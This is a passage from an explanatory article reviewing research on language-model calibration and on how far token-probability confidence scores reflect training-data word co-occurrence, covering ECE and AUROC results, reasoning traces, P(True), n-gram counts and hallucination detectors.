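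*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests whether post-training itself or the chat format causes the overconfidence. Assistants normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks what the user wrote and what the assistant wrote. The researchers ran each assistant on MMLU with and without its template, and compared both sets of results with the base model's.

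| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant with template | ECE, base | ECE, assistant without template | ECE, assistant with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
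| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average ECE is 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the assistants without the template and 0.22 with it. Post-training accounts for most of the increase, and the template adds a little. As in earlier results, ECE rises in all six models, but by very different amounts. It roughly doubles for Llama 3.1 70B and grows almost sevenfold for Gemma 3 4B.

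A model that gave every answer a probability of 1 would have an ECE equal to the share of questions it got wrong. Gemma 3 4B with its template fits this pattern, with 42% of the questions wrong and an ECE of 0.42. Gemma 3 27B comes close, with 26% wrong and an ECE of 0.245. Llama 3.1 70B gets 21% wrong but has an ECE of only 0.11, so its scores must be well below 1 on a fair number of questions.

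(Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options of each question, but the values look like errors for the chosen option alone. Averaged over all four, a Gemma 3 4B that was always certain would have an ECE of about 0.21.)

These results seem to disagree with Plaut and colleagues about capability. In all three families, the larger and more accurate assistant has the lower ECE, and across the six assistants the correlation between accuracy and ECE is about −0.87. But the more accurate assistants' scores may not be more informative. If a model gives nearly every answer a score of 1, its ECE is roughly its error rate, so its ECE falls as its accuracy rises.

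Müller and colleagues make the same criticism of ECE in general. A model that gives every answer 0.99 and is right 95% of the time has a low ECE of 0.04, but its AUROC is only 50%. The better models get at a test, the less a low ECE on that test proves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't report AUROC, so their study doesn't show whether the newer assistants' scores still rank answers well.

In a broader study, Müller and colleagues tested about 20 base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on 25,316 questions from four sources: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice version of the GSM8K maths problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their scores were the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled to add up to 1.

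The rescaling matters because a letter's raw probability also depends on how likely the model is to answer with a letter at all. With the researchers' chosen prompt, the four letters together had 99% of the probability in instruction-tuned models but only 24% in base models. With a plainer prompt, they had 36% in instruction-tuned models and 59% in base models.

Müller and colleagues also found that instruction tuning worsened calibration, though by different amounts in different models. More consistently, it made scores cluster near 1, which they call polarisation. A few Mistral models were exceptions.

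They are also more pessimistic than Kadavath and colleagues about fixing the problem with temperature. They think the leading letter's logit is now so far ahead that the remaining differences are mostly noise, and that dividing them by 2.5 doesn't make them informative. They didn't test this with a range of temperatures, so it is only a prediction.

If the prediction is right, post-training now damages ranking as well as calibration. Polarisation alone doesn't prove this, because the order of scores near 1 may still be informative. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 fall into the same bin of a calibration plot, but AUROC treats them as different. Plaut and colleagues found good ranking in overconfident models.

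Calibration error was also substantially higher on the maths problems and GPQA than on MMLU. Müller and colleagues take this to mean that token probabilities are reliable when a model recalls facts and unreliable when it has to reason. That may be true, but part of the increase could be because the questions are harder. A model that gives every answer a score near 1 will have a higher ECE on any test where it makes more mistakes, whether or not the test involves reasoning.

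### A letter that comes after reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A token's probability depends on all the text before it. If the trace ends with "so the answer is B", almost any model will give B a probability close to 1, even if the working is nonsense. The letter's probability then mainly measures whether the letter matches the trace.

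The probability that a model ends up with answer $a$ to question $q$ is an average over all the traces $r$ it might write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose the model's reasoning leads to B in seven runs out of ten and to C in the other three, and the final letter always gets a probability of 0.99. Any single run will show a score of 0.99, but the overall probability that the model answers B is only about 0.70. The final letter's score leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the model will write.

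A model that answers immediately hasn't yet written anything that commits it to B or C, so its letter probabilities can reflect its uncertainty between the two. A score of 0.99 after a long reasoning trace therefore isn't comparable with 0.99 on an immediate answer, even from the same model.

The effect of reasoning depended on the model. Müller and colleagues found strongly polarised scores in OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral. The scores of Qwen3's reasoning model and two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 were less polarised and better calibrated. The researchers attribute the difference to the reasoning traces, which cover several options in the Qwen and DeepSeek models but settle on one early in the others. If a trace ends with both B and C still plausible, the probabilities of the answer letters can reflect that doubt.

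This is plausible but untested. The differences follow the company that made the model rather than its size or design, which suggests that training is the cause, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to check. The Magistral result is also harder to interpret because the model often failed to finish its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off after 4,096 tokens and added a sentence saying it would now give its answer. Its scores might have been different if it had finished on its own.

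Running the model several times avoids the problem, because each run produces a new trace. In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues had 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models write out their working ten times for each prompt. Of the four scoring methods they compared, the share of runs that agreed with one another was the best calibrated, but it took by far the most computing time.

### What multiple choice leaves out

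Multiple choice makes a score easier to measure, but it also makes the task easier, because the model only has to compare the listed answers instead of coming up with its own. Kadavath and colleagues say the model must see the options before it chooses. Without them, the probability of a right answer would be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

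One of their experiments shows how much the list of options helps. They replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", so the model had to determine whether any of the other options was correct. Accuracy dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help. Asking a chatbot an open question is closer to this situation, because the right answer may not be among the model's candidate answers.

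A low score is also harder to interpret in free text. Plaut and colleagues point out that it can mean the model has no good answer or that it has several. "Name a city in Australia" should produce low scores for Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, although all are correct. The researchers used multiple-choice questions partly because each has exactly one right answer.

Researchers have tried to extend the single-token approach to free text by turning each answer into a true-or-false question. After the model writes an answer, they show it the question and answer in a new prompt, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability of the token for "true". Kadavath and colleagues call this score P(True) and found that it was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt contained 20 worked examples. Without examples, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The models also judged their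 own answers less well than options that people had written, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

Later results for assistants are worse. In the long answers that Müller and colleagues collected, P(True) was close to 1 almost regardless of the answer in several models, and it had no meaningful relationship with correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) also depends on who appears to have written the answer. On MMLU, it was 0.16 higher on average when the prompt presented the same answer as the assistant's own rather than the user's. In GPT-5.2, the difference was 0.08.

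Token probabilities are hard to combine over a long answer. Müller and colleagues tried a method that compares each token with its likely alternatives, gives it a high score if most of the probability is on words that preserve the meaning, and then multiplies the scores of all the tokens. The instruction-tuned models' answers to MMLU questions averaged about 500 tokens, so nearly all the final scores were close to zero. The scores also had no meaningful relationship with correctness.

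For these reasons, GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC of 85.5% is not a good estimate of how well token probabilities would identify false names and dates in a paragraph it wrote. Phrasing made little difference to how well the letter scores ranked answers, but Kim and Kang's results show that the prompt can matter a lot even for short free-text answers.

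## How much of the score word co-occurrence explains

The evidence suggests that co-occurrence explains a good deal about which facts a model gets right, but much less about the score of an individual answer. According to the Hacker News comment, a confidence score reflects only "how often the same words came together" in the training text. Several different counts fit that description, and the best answer can depend on which one is used. None of them is a token probability.

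### Three kinds of count and a probability

Take the capital of Australia again. Suppose the training text consists of a million documents, of which 10,000 mention Australia, 8,000 mention Sydney and 1,500 mention Canberra. Australia appears together with Sydney in 4,000 documents and with Canberra in 1,200. (These numbers are invented, and the last two rows of the table reuse invented numbers from earlier examples.)

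| Quantity | Formula | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | $C(o)/N$ | 0.008 | 0.0015 |
| Joint count | $C(s,o)$ | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Conditional probability | $C(s,o)/C(s)$ | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Pointwise mutual information | $\ln \dfrac{C(s,o)/C(s)}{C(o)/N}$ | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Phrase continuation | $C(\text{prompt}+o)/C(\text{prompt})$ | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Token probability | softmax of the model's logits | 0.30 | 0.62 |

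Here $s$ is the subject (Australia), $o$ is a candidate answer and $N$ is the number of documents. In the first four rows, $C$ counts the documents that contain a word or a pair of words. In the phrase row, it counts how often the exact phrase occurs.

Word frequency doesn't depend on the question, but it affects scores. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA, a model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right, had an average confidence of 0.68 on tokens that occurred 10 to 100 times in a dataset and 0.88 on those that occurred more than 100,000 times. The most common tokens include words like "the", which are easy to predict and carry no factual information.

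How often an answer label appears in training text could also affect the multiple-choice scores discussed earlier. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) counted answer labels in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text, and found "c)" about twice as often as "d)". The largest of the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, completed frequent phrases more easily than rare ones.

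The next three rows use **document co-occurrence**. The joint count and the conditional probability rank the answers to a question in the same order, because the conditional probability is the joint count divided by $C(s)$, which is the same for every answer. The conditional probabilities don't have to add up to 1, since a document can mention both cities.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for words that are common everywhere. Sydney is 50 times more common in documents that mention Australia than in documents generally, and Canberra is 80 times more common, so PMI ranks Canberra higher, while the joint count ranks Sydney higher. However, PMI is biased towards very rare words. If a village appears in only one document, and that document also mentions Australia, its PMI is 4.6, which is higher than Canberra's 4.4.

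Document counts also don't reflect what is being asked about the subject. "The capital of Australia is", "The largest city in Australia is" and "The capital of Australia is not" are all about Australia, so the number of documents that mention both Australia and Canberra is the same for all three. If a score depended only on that number, Canberra would get the same score after each prompt.

**Phrase continuation** does take the wording into account, and it resembles a token probability more than the other counts do, but most prompts have no count.

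### Prompts that never occurred in training

If a prompt never occurred in the training text, its phrase-continuation estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined rather than low.

Even ordinary phrases can be missing from a model's training text. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched 1.3 trillion tokens of training text for short phrases from three sets of questions. In NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, 21% of the four-token phrases and 44% of the five-token phrases never occurred in that text. One of the missing phrases was "asked king to send him". Most full questions are longer than five tokens, so a model will have seen few of them word for word.

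There are ways to patch a count-based estimate. One is to back off to a shorter phrase. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, describe a version called the ∞-gram model, which finds the longest ending of the prompt that does occur in the training text and uses its count:

$$P_\infty(t \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{C(\text{longest known ending} + t)}{C(\text{longest known ending})}$$

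Suppose the prompt is "Australia's parliament moved in 1927 to a purpose-built city called", and the longest known ending is "a purpose-built city called". The estimate then comes from passages about any purpose-built city, including Brasília and Islamabad. It doesn't use the mention of Australia, whereas a language model can use the whole prompt.

Another patch is to add a small constant to every count. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues score a text by averaging over all its phrases of $n$ tokens:

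$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln\frac{C(g_k)+\epsilon}{C(g_k^-)+\epsilon}$$

where $g_k$ is a phrase, $g_k^-$ is the same phrase without its last token, $K$ is the number of phrases and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$. This avoids division by zero but has an odd side effect. If the first part of a phrase never occurred, the ratio is exactly 1, as if the last token were certain. If the first part occurred once but never with that last token, the ratio is about $10^{-8}$. The researchers found that five-token phrases worked worse than three- or four-token ones and blamed missing phrases, which fits.

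These patches give an estimate for any prompt, but only by discarding context or using a made-up value. A language model instead generalises from similar passages.

### How far counts alone can get

Because exact phrases are often missing, studies of factual knowledge usually count documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, did this for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open GPT-3-style models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Both were trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count words in the models' training text.

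The questions came from LAMA, a dataset of facts such as "Canada, capital, Ottawa", covering 41 relations. The models completed sentences like "The capital of Canada is", and an answer counted as correct if the model ranked the right word first. The researchers also answered the questions without a model, by ranking the candidate words by word frequency, joint count or pointwise mutual information (PMI).

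Choosing by joint count from a tightly restricted list of candidates gave the right answer about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J, the largest model tested.

The result is impressive for a method that ignores the question, but the candidate lists supplied some of the information about each relation that the counts lack. Each list contained only words that correctly answer some question about that relation, so the list for birthplaces excluded every language, religion and musical instrument. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that GPT-J was ranking by count. Two methods that are each right 60% of the time could both be right on as few as 20% of the questions.

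Better evidence is that the models were less accurate when the right answer appeared in a smaller share of the documents about the subject. The pattern persisted in larger models and after further training on LAMA facts. It also appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the researchers had to use the Pile as a stand-in for OpenAI's training text.

In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the model's answer had a higher joint count than the correct answer. For example, it gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appears with it in 19. It also said that Google (5,167 documents) owned Bell Labs, when the correct answer was Nokia (1,744). The counts are based only on matching names, so some of the London documents may be about other Tim Mitchells.

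The share of such failures depends heavily on how often the right answer appears with the subject:

| Average share of the subject's documents that mention the right answer | Failures in which GPT-J's answer had a higher count |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 72% | 15% |
| 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 56% |
| 9% | 70% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 1% | 95% |

Some of this trend follows from arithmetic. If the right answer appears in every document about the subject, no other word can have a higher count, so the first row has to be 0%. If the right answer appears in only 1% of them, almost any plausible wrong answer will have a higher count.

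GPT-J's wrong answers are more telling, because on average they appeared in at least 26% of the subject's documents in every row, including the last. GPT-J seems to have favored words that often appear with the subject. The study recorded which answer GPT-J ranked highest but not that answer's score, though other experiments show that spurious associations can raise confidence in wrong answers.

In the other 62% of failures, GPT-J's answer had no higher count than the right answer. Picking the candidate with the highest count would have avoided these mistakes, except perhaps in a tie. Most of the errors therefore need another explanation, even in the study that people most often cite for co-occurrence bias.

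Kang and Choi illustrate the bias with an example they label hypothetical, in which a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada. Its counts of 246 and 19 are the same as those for London and Detroit in the Tim Mitchell case. Later papers, including *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024), have repeated the example as a real error.

Kang and Choi also tried to remove the bias by leaving out up to half of the training facts, starting with those whose subject and answer co-occurred most. GPT-J then learned more of the rare facts it was shown but fewer of the frequent ones, and it got no better at rare facts it hadn't been shown.

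### Newer models with open training text

Models newer than GPT-J show a similar link between frequency and recall. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They counted the training documents that mention both a fact's subject and its answer. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

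That correlation is very strong, but it is little help in predicting whether OLMo will recall a particular fact. The researchers tried to make that prediction by checking whether each fact's count was above a cutoff, choosing the best cutoff for each language. In an analysis that left out facts written identically in several languages, this rule correctly predicted the result for 751 of 914 English facts (82.2%). Predicting that OLMo would recall every fact would have been correct for 747 (81.7%).

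The rule did no better in Arabic, where it was right about 988 of 1,197 facts. Predicting that OLMo would recall none of them would have been right about 987. Some of the 0.93 may therefore come from differences between languages, since English word pairs are common and OLMo usually recalls the facts, while Arabic pairs are rare and it usually doesn't. However, recall also tended to rise with frequency within each language.

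OLMo recalled 209 Arabic facts whose co-occurrence counts were below the cutoff. The researchers think it mostly learned such facts in English and transferred them. If so, a model can produce the right word in a language where that word has seldom appeared with the subject. Many of these facts involved relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, so some may have been lucky guesses.

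*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) counts mentions more carefully, by labelling which person, place or thing each mention in English Wikipedia refers to. "The team" can then count as a mention of the Buffalo Bills, while "Buffalo" doesn't if it means the city. In 12 small models trained on Wikipedia, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than counts of either one alone or Wikipedia page views.

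Still, frequency alone didn't determine which facts a model knew. As training went on, the study's largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts in the most frequent group and learned 8% of those in the rarest. It did better on frequent facts when the passages named both the subject and the answer explicitly.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger exception. Given five worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together in only about 21 passages on average. The researchers don't know how the model does this.

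These results show whether the model answers correctly, not how much probability it gives the answer. A model could recall two common facts correctly but give one answer a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.99. Few studies compare co-occurrence counts with these probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tested whether word co-occurrence predicts the probabilities that Pythia models give to correct answers. For each question, they looked for related phrases in the question and the correct answer, and used document counts to compute the conditional probability of the answer phrase given the question phrase. They then checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to answers with higher values. The link was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for the exam questions in MMLU and insignificant for translation. It strengthened with model size only for trivia.

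For trivia, word co-occurrence partly explains the score as well as accuracy. But the counts alone don't determine whether a model answers correctly. The Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, and those with fewer than 410 million parameters got almost no trivia questions right, however often the phrases appeared together in it.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and probability in the newer OLMo 2 models, using multiple-choice questions about facts in the training text and about events after the models' release. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 80% to 83% of the questions about seen facts correctly, with a normalised probability of 54% to 57%. For later events, it answered 44% correctly, with a normalised probability of 30% to 32%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers kept only the later events that the models had always got wrong when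 asked open questions about them.

Their 13-billion-parameter model had a normalised probability of only about 30% on seen facts, compared with 57% to 63% for the 7-billion-parameter model, although the larger model got more of them right. The two models come from the same family and learned from much the same text, so differences in word counts can't plausibly explain why one model's scores were about half the other's.

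Merullo and colleagues trained a program to use the log-probability of the right answer, and how often the model got it right, to estimate how often a subject and answer co-occur. When they applied the program to a model it wasn't trained on, its estimates for GPT-J were within a factor of ten of the true count 66% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the average. For OLMo, the program did worse than guessing the average, at 60% compared with 67%.

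If scores simply recorded co-occurrence, the program should have estimated the counts much better. But the test isn't very sensitive. Most of the counts are close to the average, so guessing the average is hard to beat, and the program had to make estimates for kinds of facts it hadn't seen.

### Facts that are both frequent and true

If many documents state a fact, its subject and answer often appear together, the model has many chances to learn the fact, and the fact is probably true. Co-occurrence counts, scores and correctness can therefore rise together, whether the model learned the fact or only which words tend to co-occur.

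A score based only on frequency could be a useful guide to correctness. Suppose a model answers 800 questions about common facts and gets 90% right, and 200 questions about rare facts and gets 40% right. It gives every answer about a common fact a score of 0.9 and every answer about a rare fact a score of 0.4. These scores are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 75%, although they reflect only how common the fact is.

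Within either group of questions, though, the AUROC would be only 50%. To find out whether real scores reflect more than frequency, researchers have to separate it from the other things that affect a model's answer.

One way to test how much co-occurrence explains is to change the prompt while keeping the training text fixed. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) put a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about Poland's capital. They tried 62,992 combinations of country and city on Pythia and GPT-2 models. The models often answered with the false city, even though Poland and Warsaw still appeared together just as often in the training text.

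Frequency still had an effect, as the models were more likely to give the real capital when the country or the false city was common in the Pile. Larger models also gave the real capital more often, although the largest Pythia model in the study had only 2.8 billion parameters.

Yu and colleagues also changed the answers of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model by reversing and weakening the output of a single attention head, a small component that moves information between positions in the text. With the prompt and training text unchanged, the model then gave the false city 88% of the time and the real capital 4% of the time.

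Repeating a name from earlier in a text is also a pattern in the training text, but it is a pattern across millions of passages about different things, not a count of how often "Poland" and "London" appeared together. If "co-occurrence" includes every regularity that a model could learn from text, then the claim that scores reflect only co-occurrence is true of any base model and does not imply that its scores are uninformative.

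### Counts against log-probabilities

The most direct test of the popular view is whether word co-occurrence counts predict a model's mistakes as well as its scores do. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested this with RedPajama-INCITE, an open family of models whose training text they had searched. The 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models answered questions from three sets: TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which they had to answer from memory, and CoQA, where a passage contained the answer. In the main analysis, the researchers counted any answer that didn't exactly match an accepted one as a hallucination, even if it was correct but worded differently.

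The score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The counts covered phrases of up to five tokens from the question, phrases of one or two tokens from the answer, the whole answer, and key phrases that GPT-4o extracted from the question.

When each measure was used alone, log-probability ranked answers better than the counts on all three datasets. Question counts had an AUROC of about 60% on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and were no help on CoQA. Answer counts were harder to use because very common answers were often hallucinations, which the researchers attribute to memorised or stock phrases. On CoQA, however, answers that were common in the training text were noticeably more likely to be right.

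The researchers then trained simple programs to separate hallucinations from right answers. Half of the answers in each set were hallucinations, so guessing would give 50%. These are the results for a small decision tree and the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Questions | Log-probability only | With raw counts added | With n-gram scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
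| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% | 71.2% |

Raw counts added one or two percentage points on TriviaQA and CoQA. The n-gram scores, which use the smoothed formula above, added nothing there.

There are three reasons to be careful with the 14-point gain on NQ-Open, even though it looks much more important. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 14 points. The versions with counts also included the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not explain the whole gain. And some of the outputs classed as hallucinations weren't false answers, because the model had just written "Q:", the label that starts a new question. That output has a distinctive phrase count, so a decision tree can learn to spot it without learning anything about facts.

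The log-probability also failed on NQ-Open under a looser rule for matching answers. A decision tree using only the log-probability was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Adding raw counts raised this to 61%.

These results are evidence against the comment's claim that the log-probability reflects only word co-occurrence. If it were just a record of these phrase counts, the counts should have predicted mistakes about as well as it did, but they usually did much worse. Adding the counts to the log-probability also improved the predictions, which would not have happened if the log-probability were already a complete record of them.

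Co-occurrence might explain more of the score than the study found, because the study counted short, exact phrases and not how often the subject and the answer appeared in the same document. That document count was the best predictor of accuracy in LMEnt. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers caution that the results may not hold for larger ones with more elaborate post-training.

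### Two ways to store a fact

A model that gives the right answer could have learned the fact itself or only that certain words follow others. Zhang, Li and Wu tried to produce each kind of knowledge separately by teaching invented facts to Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 7B. One fact was that the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and another was that Copperton is famous for its lion.

Some copies of the models learned from plain statements, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", in ten different wordings. Others learned from indirect texts. An example with real names would say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is coloured green. France appears equally often with all three cities, so a model has to connect the two statements to learn that Paris is the capital.

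The researchers told the two kinds of knowledge apart by comparing probabilities. With real names, the comparisons are:

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}{P(\text{London} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}$$

$$\text{negation ratio} = \frac{P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}{P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is not})}$$

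If a model has learned the fact, its comparison ratio and negation ratio should both be high. If it has learned only that the words occur together, the comparison ratio will be high, but the negation ratio will be close to 1, because "not" makes little difference to which words occur together.

After learning from plain statements, the models had a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio close to 1. After learning from indirect texts, both ratios were high. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also did much better on questions that required using the facts:

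| Task | Plain statements | Indirect texts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question (which city is famous for its lion?) | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect reasoning (which city's famous animal runs faster?) | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question (which animal is Andoria's capital famous for?) | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Using a larger model didn't help. After learning from plain statements, the 70-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 42.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 35.0% of the two-step questions.

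Zhang, Li and Wu call what the models learned from plain statements "co-occurrence statistics", but it seems narrower than document co-occurrence and closer to phrase continuation, which is predicting the word that follows a given phrase. A table of joint counts would do very well on the multiple-choice questions, since Copperton appears with "lion" more often than with "tiger". It would also handle reversed questions, because a joint count is the same in both directions. The models did poorly on both tasks.

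The two kinds of knowledge were also stored in different parts of the network, which is a stack of layers that each process the output of the one below. The researchers undid the new training in one set of layers at a time and checked what the model could still answer.

When the model was trained on plain statements, its answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while its answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. When it was trained on indirect texts, both kinds of answers depended on the lowest third. The researchers conclude that word associations are stored mostly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

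They tested this by training the 8-billion-parameter model on plain statements, resetting the upper two-thirds of its layers, and training it on the same statements again. Its accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple-choice questions and from 38.8% to 51.2% on two-step questions. This supports the idea that learning the easy word association had kept the model from learning the fact properly.

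These results come from brief further training on a small number of facts. Zhang, Li and Wu didn't test pretraining from scratch. In pretraining, common facts appear in many different contexts, some of them more like the indirect texts, so the model's knowledge of them may be less brittle. A fact that the training text states only once, in one plain sentence, seems more likely to be learned as a mere association between words.

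An ordinary confidence score can't show which kind of knowledge produced it. Both sets of Llama models answered simple questions almost perfectly and scored the right city much higher than another one. The two sets differed only when the researchers added "not" to the prompt or asked a question that required using the fact.

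## Wrong answers with high scores

Wrong answers can get similarly high scores for different reasons. The training text may link the wrong words together, or the model may repeat a common falsehood, give an outdated fact, fail to use information it has, or make a calculation error.

### When an association beats the fact

Kang and Choi found that GPT-J's wrong answers tended to be words that often appear with the subject, but they didn't record those answers' scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such associations themselves so that they could control their strength.

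The researchers created 20,000 fictional people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to attribute values, and each person received the linked value with probability $\rho$ and a random value otherwise. A surname therefore gives no information about birth city when $\rho = 0$, while the city linked to it is correct at least nine times out of ten when $\rho = 0.9$.

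The researchers trained small models similar to GPT-2 on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, and then on questions and answers about half of them. For the main test, they took 2,000 people from the training text and turned them into strangers by changing their middle names. They asked the model where the original people and the strangers were born. A detector then had to pick out the answers about strangers, which the model must have made up. They tried several detectors:

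- perplexity and two measures of entropy, all computed from token probabilities
- a statistic based on the model's attention heads
- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity

Some of these worked well when surname and city were unrelated, but all of them got worse as the link between the two became stronger, and most failed at $\rho = 0.9$. The same thing happened when the researchers trained SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the biographies.

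The likely reason is that when surnames predict birthplace, the model can put most of its probability on one city, so a stranger's score looks like that of someone in the training text. The model has no basis for choosing a stranger's birthplace if surnames give no clue, and it spreads its probability over many cities. Consistent with this explanation, the models' answers about strangers increasingly followed the surname rule.

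The clue can also be the way a question is phrased. In another version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues tied one phrasing to questions about people's professions. Perplexity's AUROC was nearly 100% without this tie and dropped sharply as they strengthened it.

However, the strangers have no true birthplace, so the experiment counts every answer about them as a hallucination. If the researchers had generated new people by the same rules, guessing from the surname at $\rho = 0.9$ would have been right more than 90% of the time, and a score of 0.9 would have been roughly accurate. The detectors failed to tell remembered facts from good guesses, which is a different task from telling true answers from false ones. Someone checking a biography still needs to know whether the model remembered a fact or guessed it.

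### Associations in real questions

The researchers also tested four large models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each question ten times and took the model's most common answer. To estimate how strongly the training text links the question to that answer, they used Wikipedia:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both the question's and the answer's names}}{\text{articles that mention either}}$$

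If 1,000 articles mention at least one of two names and 50 of them mention both, $J$ is 0.05. The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by this overlap.

The same detectors as before could be used on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Every detector did worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

The researchers had only limited access to GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, so they measured these models' confidence using the ratings the models generated on a scale from 1 to 5 and the number of the ten answers that agreed. Both measures rose with the overlap. This suggests that the models were more confident when the names had a strong link, but it is not evidence about their token probabilities.

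Wikipedia overlap is only a proxy for a spurious association. Wikipedia is a small part of these models' training data, and two names can appear together because a true fact connects them. Some of the rise in confidence may therefore come from correct answers. The poor detection is harder to explain this way, because the detectors had to separate right from wrong answers within each group. However, the groups may also have contained different kinds of questions.

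One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. These are the overlaps:

| Name in the question | Association for Computing Machinery (wrong) | American Academy of Arts and Sciences (right) |
|---|---|---|
| "computer scientist" | 0.0785 | 0.0099 |
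| "Sarita Vikram Adve" | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the phrase "computer scientist", whose overlap with the wrong answer is eight times as high as its overlap with the correct one. Adve's name also overlaps more with the wrong society, though both overlaps are tiny. A model can give that answer even if nobody has written that this society elected her in 2020.

### Why no cutoff catches the exceptions

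Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that confidence can't detect this kind of error. Their simplified setting has two kinds of cases. In the first, a visible feature predicts the answer correctly 99% of the time, much as a surname ending in "kov" might suggest a Russian birthplace. In the second, two answers are equally likely, so a model can only know the right one by memorising that case.

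The model gives each case a number, usually between −1 and 1. The sign is its answer and the size is its confidence. A detector rejects any answer whose confidence is below a fixed cutoff. The argument compares three ways of learning:

1. A model that prefers smooth, simple patterns learns the rule but ignores individual facts. Its confidence approaches 0.98 wherever the rule applies and 0 everywhere else, including on coin tosses from its training data.
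2. A model that only memorises is confident about its training cases and gives 0 to everything new. Its guesses are easy to detect, but it has learned nothing that it can apply to a new case.
3. A model that memorises its training data and also generalises well is the closest of the three to a language model. Its confidence on new cases still approaches 0.98 wherever the rule applies.

With the third model, any cutoff below 0.98 accepts the guesses that follow the rule. The proof covers certain kinds of regression and, by extension, extremely wide neural networks. Real language models are more complicated, so the proof is a reason to expect the problem in them but doesn't show that they have it.

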